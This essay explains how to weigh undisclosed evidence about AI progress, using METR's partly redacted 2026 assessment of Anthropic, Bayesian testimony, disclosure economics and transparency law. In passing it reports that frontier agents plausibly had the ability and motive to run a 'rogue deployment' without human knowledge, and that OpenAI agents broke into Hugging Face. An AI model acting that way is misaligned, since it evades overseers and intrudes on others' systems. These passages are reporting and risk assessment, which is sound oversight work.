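In 2007 the philosopher Richard Feldman proposed the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that a reason to think there is evidence for a claim is also a reason to believe the claim. Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, imagine that all the researchers studying a question announce that they have found excellent evidence for one answer, then die before revealing it. Everyone else still has a reason to believe that answer without knowing what the evidence was.

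Feldman used the slogan to argue about disagreement. Eder and Brössel's *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence* discusses one of his examples, in which a detective has evidence incriminating a suspect called Lefty, while a colleague has evidence incriminating another called Righty. Each detective is justified in suspecting the man their own evidence incriminates until they hear about the other's evidence. If the evidence against each suspect then seems equally strong, both detectives should suspend judgment, even if they never see each other's evidence.

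Fitelson (2011) showed in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* that the simple version of the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" is false. Suppose John has seen a card drawn at random from a full pack, and Jim learns only that it is black. For Jim, the chance that John knows the card is the ace of spades doubles from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and that knowledge would prove that the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace is still 1 in 13, because the same news ruled out the two red aces.

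AI companies can produce the same situation. News that a company has finished a large internal study of its own progress makes it more likely that the company has strong evidence that AGI is near, but also more likely that it has strong evidence that AGI is far away, so the news alone shouldn't move a forecast. Redacted pages shouldn't either, unless someone who has read them reveals which way the evidence points. METR did this when it wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative for its conclusions.

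Philosophers have tried to work out when the slogan does hold. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, adds the condition that, once we know whether the evidence exists, learning the news must not make the claim less likely. Fitelson's card example fails this condition. If the card isn't the ace of spades, the chance that it is an ace is 3 in 51, or about 6%, and learning that it is black lowers this to 1 in 25, or 4%.

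In Roche's example of news that passes, an email gave tomorrow as the date of a meeting, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is today. The colleague has probably seen a correction, and nothing about their confidence suggests that the meeting is tomorrow. An executive's hint about secret breakthroughs might fail if it comes just as the company is running out of money. The hint makes it a little more likely that a breakthrough exists, but if there isn't one, it suggests that the company is in trouble.

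Tal and Comesaña thought Roche's condition was too strict and proposed a weaker one, which other philosophers attacked with counterexamples. In *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, McCutcheon argued that two of the attacks failed and made another that he thought succeeded. Roche's condition always works, because it follows from the rules of probability, but some good evidence of evidence doesn't meet it.

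Eder and Brössel conclude that a person should simply adopt someone else's opinion if the other person has all of the first person's evidence and more, the evidence is true, and both reason from it in the same way. Extra evidence alone isn't enough. A patient knows more than the doctor about where an ankle hurts and how it bent, but the doctor doesn't adopt the patient's diagnosis.

METR's reviewers had access to the public evidence about Anthropic's pace and much more, so an outsider who trusts their reasoning has good reason to adopt their estimate of it. This argument is much weaker for the date of AGI, which also depends on messy work, chips and other matters that outsiders may have studied more closely than the reviewers have.

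### What a person's word is worth

How far a forecaster should move depends on how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) of arriving by the end of 2027, then hears from either an enthusiastic executive or a careful reviewer, both of whom have seen private data. All the figures in the table are invented for illustration.

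| | Executive | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "AGI is near" if it is | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of saying "AGI is near" if it isn't | 60% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 4 |
| Forecast if the speaker says it | 27% | 50% |
| Forecast if the speaker doesn't say it | 6% | 6% |

By Bayes' rule, the executive's statement changes the odds to 1.5 to 4, or 27%, and the reviewer's changes them to 4 to 4, or 50%. The executive is more likely than the reviewer to say AGI is near when it is, but the executive's statement is weaker evidence because the executive would probably make it even if AGI were not near. The executive's silence would be much more informative and should lower the forecast to 6%, because the executive nearly always says AGI is near.

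However strong the hidden data are, the listener gets only the reviewer's conclusion. If the reviewer says "near" 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than

$$\frac{1}{0.2} = 5.$$

Even a reviewer who never missed a true case could therefore raise the forecast to at most 56%. A forecaster who hasn't seen the data may be right to move only moderately, even if the data would convince anyone who saw them.

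Doubts about the reviewer also weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that this reviewer would have said "near" whatever the data showed, perhaps out of loyalty to the company or long-held beliefs about AI. The chance of the reviewer saying "near" is then 84% if it is true and 36% if it is false. The ratio of these chances falls from 4 to 2.3, so the forecast rises to 37% instead of 50%.

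METR did not testify that AGI was near. It testified that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed, and forecasters supplied the rest of the argument. Suppose a forecaster gave that doubling a 25% chance before the report. The same forecaster thinks AGI has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the pace has doubled and a 15% chance if it hasn't, which averages out at 20%. If METR's report was nine times as likely to appear in a world where the pace had doubled, the chance of a doubling rises from 25% to 75%. The chance of AGI becomes

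$$0.75 \times 35\% + 0.25 \times 15\% = 30\%.$$

A very large change of mind about Anthropic has changed the AGI forecast only modestly. Even certainty about the doubling would raise it only to 35%. A forecaster who thinks faster research leads almost directly to AGI would use a much higher figure than 35% and move further, but METR's hidden data wouldn't be the reason for the difference.

### Ten commentators and one report

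After METR published its assessment, many people wrote that AGI now looked closer. If ten commentators all rely on the same redacted report and none has seen the missing evidence, together they supply only one piece of evidence about Anthropic's pace, the report itself.

Counting the reviewer from the table twice would multiply the odds by 4 twice, from 1:4 to 16:4, and give a forecast of 80% instead of 50%. Counting the same reviewer ten times would give 99.9996%. Readers unintentionally make the same mistake when they see one finding in a newsletter, a podcast and a newspaper, and feel a little surer each time.

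Eder and Brössel give a formula that avoids it. Measured in logarithms, the strength of two pieces of evidence is the sum of their separate strengths plus an adjustment for how they fit together. With logarithms to base 2, a likelihood ratio of 4 has a strength of 2. If the second piece simply repeats the first, the adjustment is −2, so the total is

$$2 + 2 - 2 = 2,$$

the same as before. If the two are independent, the adjustment is zero and the total really is 4.

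Most cases fall in between. Suppose a second reviewer examines the same internal data and agrees. The first reviewer is then less likely to have misread the data, but the data themselves could still be misleading. If each reviewer misreads them one time in 20, and the rest of their errors come from the data, a second reviewer raises the forecast from 50% to about 55%, and no number of extra reviewers could take it past 56%. Different data would help far more, and a second company's data, if equally strong and independent, would justify the 80%.

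OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss comes closest to that, but it isn't fully independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from each other.

Commentators who have seen no private data can still find mistakes in the published analysis or notice that it conflicts with something else they know. If several capable critics have looked for serious errors and found none, that is some reason to trust the part they could read, but their agreement about the redacted part adds no evidence.

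### What silence means

People often suspect that a company withholding its data has something bad to hide. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out when that suspicion is justified. In his model, a salesman can report or conceal what he knows about a product but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer could check. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

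In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains the reasoning with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with 3.8 or more tell employers their average. Employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the rest. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing. Once they do, the average for silent students falls to 2.45, so those above 2.45 disclose too. This continues until only the students with the lowest grades, who have nothing to gain from disclosure, stay silent.

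The argument depends on two assumptions that often fail. The economist Robert Verrecchia dropped one of them, that disclosure does the discloser no harm. If telling an employer hurts a student as much as losing half a grade point, only students above 3.0 will do it. A student with exactly 3.0 does equally well either way, because disclosing leaves the equivalent of a 2.5, which is what employers expect of a silent student. Silence is still slightly bad news, since the overall average is 3.0, but many silent students have respectable grades. If the loss is a full point or more, nobody discloses and employers learn nothing from silence.

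The other assumption is that the audience knows the silent party has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of Dye's explanations, as Smith presents it, is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Suppose a fifth of the students haven't received their grades and can't prove it. Those who have then disclose their grades only if they are above about 2.6, and employers expect about 2.6 from anyone who is silent. A student with a 2.2 gains by staying silent, because employers can't tell that student from one who is still waiting.

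Uncertain measurements can also help a company hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI companies may not know how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, so a company that publishes no estimate may have a disappointing one or none that it trusts.

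A company can also mislead by publishing only some of its results. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. Suppose a company runs 40 tests, each with a 10% chance of appearing to show a striking acceleration when nothing has changed. It has a 58% chance of getting at least four striking results by luck. If it publishes only four of these, a reader who thinks it ran no other tests will calculate the chance of getting four out of four by luck as 1 in 10,000. The reader needs to know how many tests there were and who chose which to publish.

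### When talk costs nothing

In Milgrom's model, a salesman can hide facts but not invent them. But when an executive says in an interview that AGI is close, nobody can check the claim at the time, and the executive may face little penalty for being wrong. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can carry information if the speaker and listener want similar things, but that the messages become vaguer as their interests diverge.

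*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a version simple enough to solve. Suppose a company's progress towards AGI is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100, and the company wants the public to believe it is 10 points further along than it is. If the public took exact numbers at face value, the company would add 10 to the true number. The public would expect this and subtract 10, so the company would add more, and exact numbers would become useless.

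The company can still credibly send a rougher message by saying only whether it is above or below 30. The public will guess 65 if it hears "above" and 15 if it hears "below". A company at exactly 30 would like the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one message. Companies further along prefer "above" and those less far along prefer "below", so both tell the truth. If the company wants to add only 2 points to the public's estimate, it can credibly distinguish up to five levels. If it wants to add 25 or more, nothing it says is informative.

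The "above 30" message covers more than two thirds of the scale. Similarly, a biased speaker may honestly say "AGI is near" when the truth is anything from a good year to the last step before AGI. Talk carries no information when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. For example, an executive who wants investors to buy shares in both good years and bad has no reason to change the message.

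Most corporate statements fall between verified facts and cheap talk, which carries no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as opposite ends of a range. A claim in a securities filing, where a false statement can bring legal penalties, deserves more weight than the same claim on a podcast.

Listeners can benefit from hearing several speakers. Wolitzky shows that two biased experts may both tell the truth if the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way that neither wants. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when speakers lose something by disclosing information, each may reveal less because others are also speaking, and the audience can learn less than it would from one speaker. AI companies do lose something by disclosing information, so more competition between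 them won't necessarily make the public better informed.

### A company that wants to look advanced and keep its methods

An AI company attracts investors and recruits by seeming advanced, but it may lose its lead by revealing its methods. In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs the same whatever the news is, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticized. For an AI company, the cost probably rises with the quality of its methods, because competitors gain more from copying better ones.

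This can reverse the usual suspicion about silence. Suppose a company's data are equally likely to show a weak, moderate or dramatic speed-up from AI. The table gives invented values for how much the company gains from its reputation and loses by publishing the details.

| What the data show | Gain if the public knows | Cost of publishing | Result of publishing | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
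| Weak speed-up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Moderate speed-up | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Dramatic speed-up | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If only companies with moderate results publish, the public will think a silent company is equally likely to have weak or dramatic results, and give it the average reputation of 1.5. No company then gains by changing its choice. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms also disclose only middling news, because very good news would prompt another party to harm them. In such cases silence should make a forecaster less certain without moving the forecast much in either direction.

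METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That reason applies more to evidence that AI greatly accelerates some part of research, and how, than to evidence that AI hardly helps. If Anthropic redacted only for that reason, the public version probably makes the case for acceleration look weaker than it is. If it also removed evidence that embarrassed it, the public version could make the case look stronger than it is. Either way, METR saw the full evidence before reaching its conclusions, so the redactions make them harder to check but don't change them.

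Anthropic has conflicting interests. A finding that AI is rapidly speeding up its research may impress investors, but it also strengthens calls for regulation or a pause, which gives the company some reason to play the finding down. This conflict makes the company's statements harder to interpret, because readers can correct for a bias only if they know its direction.

A different selection problem affects conclusions about the whole industry. If companies invite reviewers only when their data are impressive, published assessments will describe the companies progressing fastest. METR's findings about Anthropic could therefore be entirely accurate but unrepresentative of other companies.

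### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad argues that a claim as extraordinary as the singularity hypothesis needs very good evidence. Bayes' rule supports this if "extraordinary" means that the claim was improbable before the evidence arrived. The table applies the examples of the invented executive and reviewer to listeners with different starting probabilities.

| Starting forecast | After the executive | After the reviewer | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
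|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4% | 99 |
| 5% | 7% | 17% | 19 |
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 4 |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 1 |

Two people can therefore hear the same testimony, trust it equally and still reach very different probabilities. A listener who moves from 1% to 4% has taken the reviewer's testimony into account. But a reviewer who raises false alarms 20% of the time can never provide a likelihood ratio above 5, so this listener would need different evidence, such as published data or a working system, to move much higher.

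A forecaster should start with an especially low probability for the kind of claim that many people make and few get right. Suppose 200 researchers each say they have a secret method that will lead to AGI within two years, and at most one can be right. Each claim starts with a probability of at most 0.5%, and a reviewer's endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise it to only about 2%.

The rule can mislead people who apply it to the wrong claim. Many forecasters find "AGI will arrive in 2027" extraordinary, but "Anthropic's progress has sped up" is much less so, given its models' public scores. METR's evidence is about Anthropic's progress, so a sceptic can accept METR's finding and still demand far more evidence for the 2027 date.

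The AI Futures Project's November forecast shows how much an update depends on the starting probability. Under even its most aggressive model, the speed-up implied by METR's estimates had less than a 4% chance. If the group believed the 4%, a reviewer with a ratio of 4 should have moved it only to about 14%. Instead, one of its methods kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, which treats the estimate as certain. The group had good reason to doubt the 4%, but a forecaster who distrusts a model's probability should state a different one before using the report. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the change came from trusting METR and how much from rejecting the model's probability.

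### Giving unseen data no weight

METR's report of a doubling seems to deserve some weight, even though no one else can inspect the evidence. Giving it none means assigning a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, as if METR were just as likely to report a doubling whether or not there had been one. That is hard to believe given METR's conduct. It had called an Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, and its assessment included analyses that showed hardly any acceleration. A reviewer who endorsed whatever the company wanted would have had little reason to do either.

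Suppose METR had spent the same 11 weeks at Anthropic, found no acceleration and published that conclusion with most of its evidence redacted. Anyone who would have found this reassuring already gives METR's word some weight, and must also do so when the conclusion is alarming.

A more serious argument for ignoring such claims is that if investors and journalists respond whenever someone mentions secret evidence, more people will mention it, including people who have none. This raises the chance of hearing the claim when it is false, which is the figure that matters most in the calculation. The argument justifies giving very little weight to speakers who lose nothing by being wrong, but it doesn't justify ignoring a reviewer whose reputation and future access to companies depend on being accurate.

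### Two forecasts instead of one

A forecaster can keep testimony separate from public evidence by recording two forecasts. Both need the same precise threshold and date. The procedure has four steps.

1. Record a forecast based on public data alone, preferably before reading the testimony.
2. Record another that includes the testimony.
3. Explain the difference: who spoke, what they had seen, how likely they were to say the same thing if it were false, and how far their evidence overlaps with evidence already counted.
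4. Write down which undisclosed evidence would change the forecast if someone published it, and by how much.

For the forecaster who put a 25% chance on Anthropic's pace having doubled, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Forecast or explanation |
|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2027, public data only | 20% |
| The same, with METR's conclusions | 30% |
| Reason for the difference | METR saw internal data, controlled its conclusions and was much more likely to report a doubling if one had occurred. Commentators who rely on its report count for nothing extra. |
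| If the redacted evidence clearly confirmed a doubling | 35% |
| If it clearly showed that the pace had not doubled | 15% |

The forecaster can use the last two figures to check the 30%. The forecaster now thinks there is a 75% chance that full publication would confirm the doubling, and 75% of 35% plus 25% of 15% is 30%. Eder and Brössel base their advice about deferring to better-informed people on a similar idea, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "reflection principle", which says that someone who expects to learn more and to reason well about it should already hold the average of the opinions they expect to have afterwards. If that average doesn't match the forecast with testimony, either the forecast or the predicted reactions are wrong.

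Publishing both numbers also helps readers avoid double counting. A reader who sees ten forecasts of 30% can't tell whether ten people studied the evidence separately or all moved because of METR's testimony. If each forecaster also published a figure based on public data alone, the reader could compare those ten figures and then count METR's testimony once.

Comparing the paired forecasts over many questions would show whether private information improves accuracy. If a forecaster's predictions with testimony turn out no more accurate than those from public data alone, the forecaster has been giving the testimony too much weight or listening to the wrong people. Kokotajlo disclosed that private information had influenced his timeline, but he didn't say what his forecast would have been without it, so nobody can later work out whether the information helped.

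After hearing the testimony, it is hard to make an honest forecast from public data alone. Company employees may not be able to, because they can't forget what they have seen at work. They could instead ask a well-informed outsider for one and record how far their own forecast differs from it.

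## How can undisclosed evidence be checked without being published?

The weight METR's conclusions deserve depends partly on the rules it works under. For the November assessment, Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish, but METR controlled its own conclusions and could tell readers when a finding depended on something redacted. Anthropic didn't pay METR. However, METR accepts free use of AI models from the companies it reviews, partly for its own research, so it isn't wholly independent of them. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

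METR could warn readers that most of its best evidence was missing only because it had the right to describe redactions. Such descriptions can also reassure readers. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed what METR had cut, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts had affected the conclusions.

METR's access and the companies' control over publication have varied a good deal, even within 2026.

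| METR review | What METR saw | What the companies could do | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March | The best internal models of four companies, and some non-public information | Approve which non-public evidence METR published | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
| Review of Anthropic's work on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
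| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data, plus interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced broader access for METR, and expected different terms in future. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, although it was the one it had the most power over. In November it removed a great deal despite having less power, probably because METR had seen far more that a competitor could use.

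Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the broader access on 15 October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

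### A survey of 16 people

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested partly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, also drew on non-public evidence from an earlier review of Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. That evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the sabotage report's public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

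METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even a unanimous "no" from 16 randomly chosen people would be compatible with as many as 17% of all staff answering "yes", since

$$0.83^{16} \approx 5\%.$$

METR also objected that the argument covered only full automation of research and left out a large acceleration before that point. Six months later, METR found that kind of acceleration at Anthropic.

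With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. The lack of public reports is useful evidence about a model that anyone can use, but it would be weak evidence about an unreleased one.

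Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR updated its review to reflect the changes, but recommended that readers use its original review, which assessed Anthropic's first argument. If a company could correct its report and keep only the favourable second review public, readers would never learn how good its first argument had been.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long and covered events up to 15 July, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the public version, Anthropic said that its research had sped up a good deal thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

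METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private report's numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-times speed-up in the pace of research. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

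The public sentence may well have been true. But a reader who knew only that the figure was between 1 and 2, and thought every value in that range equally likely, would have guessed 1.5, a 50% increase. The indicator implied a 97% increase, almost twice as much. An outside reviewer is especially useful for finding this kind of problem, because fact-checking would not have shown the public sentence to be wrong.

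In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They disagreed about how close the company had come to its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. Readers waited about 12 weeks for this correction. If Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, the company would have advanced as far in that time as it previously did in almost six months.

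### Reviewing four companies at once

Reviewing several companies together reduces the risk that they invite reviewers only when their data are impressive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR tested each company's most capable internal model and could read its raw "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

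METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the findings.

The study wasn't designed to measure how fast AI was speeding up research, but a similar one could. METR could publish an average for the four companies without giving any company's own figure. This would protect outsiders' view of each company better than it would protect the companies from each other. Suppose the average speed-up were 1.6 and one company knew its own was 2. It could work out that the other three averaged

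$$\frac{4 \times 1.6 - 2}{3} \approx 1.5,$$

but not which of them was fastest, or why. The public would learn whether Anthropic was typical.

### Who checks the reviewer?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

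Dario Amodei compared outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison doesn't work, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But METR can tell the public something true about Anthropic without having the power to stop it. The worry for a forecaster is that METR might soften its findings to keep its access. METR criticised Anthropic's case in May and had received more access by October, which is some evidence against this.

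The shortage of staff is a more practical problem. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. A team as small as the one at Anthropic has to choose what evidence to request, often without knowing what exists.

Every reviewer adds another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and that in May they had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. If attackers did steal sensitive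 data from a reviewer, companies would have a good reason to show reviewers less.

Before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. One reason is that outsiders can then judge the reviewers. If a team investigates a company and publishes only a verdict, it is hard to tell a competent investigation from a friendly one. Cotra considered one METR report a fairly good example of transparency. It covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a careful reader could interpret its evidence about as well as Cotra could. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's.

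### Sealed predictions

In 1610 Galileo saw what looked like a companion on each side of Saturn. He wanted credit for the discovery without telling rivals what he had found, so he circulated a jumble of letters that could be rearranged into a Latin sentence describing it. Johannes Kepler rearranged them into a different sentence, about two moons of Mars. An anagram is weak evidence of what its author originally claimed, because the author might find a new solution after learning the right answer.

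A company could commit to a result or prediction without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file that contains it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can quickly calculate its code, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code.

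1. It writes down the claim, with enough detail that others could later judge it, and adds a long random string.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date that nobody can alter later.
3. When secrecy no longer matters, it publishes the original file. Anyone can calculate the hash again and compare.

The random string prevents others from guessing the sealed text. If a company sealed the sentence "AI speeds up our research by a factor of 1.97" without it, a rival who suspected the wording could try all 201 values from 1.00 to 3.00 and find the match at once.

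A matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published and has not changed since, but not that its contents are true. A company could seal invented test scores as easily as real ones, so a sealed result needs a reviewer who has seen the underlying data. A sealed prediction needs less review because it can later be compared with what happened.

Sealing many predictions and opening only the successes defeats the purpose. A company could publish ten hashes, each naming a different year from 2027 to 2036 for the arrival of AGI, and later open the correct one. With ten yes-or-no questions, there are

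$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible sets of answers. A company that sealed every set could later reveal one with ten correct answers out of ten and look like a brilliant forecaster.

The remedy is to publish a single numbered list of all the sealed predictions, with a date for opening each, and to count any that stay sealed as failures. Predictions outside the list must not count. Otherwise the company could post hashes of other predictions under another name and claim only the accurate ones.

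METR could use the same method for its full assessment of Anthropic. If it published a hash of the unredacted version now and Anthropic allowed the release of that version in 2028, readers could confirm that nobody had revised it with hindsight. A forecaster would learn little from the hash today. Publishing it would give METR an extra reason to be careful, but only if Anthropic agreed in advance to a release date.

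### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

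These reports go to officials but not to the public, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. They may contain little about timelines. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harms such as help with biological weapons, serious crimes committed by AI without meaningful human oversight, and models escaping their developers' control. The definition doesn't include a doubling in the pace of research, although a company might mention that as a cause of one of those harms.

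SB 53's redaction rule for documents that companies must publish is similar to METR's. A company may remove trade secrets, but it must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as secrecy permits. It must also keep the removed text for five years, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

The law also protects some whistleblowers. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and their company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But these rules don't obviously protect a researcher who only thinks that AGI is closer than the company admits, and they give less protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. At best, whistleblowing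 can reveal that a company has lied or hidden a danger, but it can't provide a regular measurement of progress.

A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, so "voluntary" is a doubtful description. Officials might learn a lot from early access, but a model that a company never plans to release could fall outside such a system. The public learns even less, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration would not disclose how the framework works.

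When a company sells shares to the public, the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the filing for the offering, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many forward-looking statements from such lawsuits, but it excludes initial public offerings, the stage Anthropic reached in October. Courts can still give some protection to predictions that come with specific warnings.

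The strength of this evidence depends partly on how easily each statement could be proved false. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of its new code in September is a factual claim a court could test. Its warning that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster research is much harder to prove false. Companies also have a reason to list every serious risk in a filing, because investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue later, so such a warning is only modest evidence that the company expects the event.

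In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that told investors its research was less than twice as fast, while holding an undisclosed indicator of 1.97, would at least have to consider whether leaving out that figure mattered.

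A legislature could also demand the hidden evidence. Anthropic refused a request from a British parliamentary committee, but the US Congress can issue subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could read the full assessment in private and report whether the redactions were justified, though many of its members would need expert help to judge the evidence, and some might leak it.

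### Figures that would help the public more than rivals

Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The commercial argument for secrecy is stronger for methods that speed up AI research than for safety methods. Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's safety methods, which they do mainly through publication. Publishing a way to make AI research faster would spread the acceleration that worries people.

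But companies can often show that their research has sped up without revealing how to speed it up. The harms from disclosure listed in this table are judgments, since only the companies know exactly what their rivals lack.

| Possible disclosure | What the public could learn | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the speed-up with its range, instead of "not yet by a factor of 2" | Whether the effect is small or close to a doubling | Very little |
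| Every answer to the same staff survey, repeated each quarter | Whether staff think AI's help is growing | Little |
| Index scores of internal models six months later, with the dates staff got access | Whether internal progress is outpacing public releases | That a certain level was possible, but not how to reach it |
| The division of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI | Whether a shortage of chips might slow progress | Something about the company's strategy |
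| Which research tasks AI speeds up most, and the methods used | Why progress has accelerated | A great deal |

The first two rows are hard to argue against. Anthropic had already published an upper limit of two for its speed-up, so a more exact figure would hardly have helped competitors. It had also let METR publish the conclusion that progress had roughly doubled, so rivals could already learn that a doubling was possible.

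Publishing internal scores after a delay is a reasonable compromise, though it works less well as research speeds up. If research moved twice as fast, data published six months late would be behind by what used to be a year of progress. A company could shorten the delay as its measured pace of research rose.

Anthropic already publishes some figures of this kind. On its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the company's figures were self-reported and unaudited. An outside reviewer could check how Anthropic chose the tasks and whether it had dropped any unfavorable ones, then publish a short verdict without revealing the tasks.

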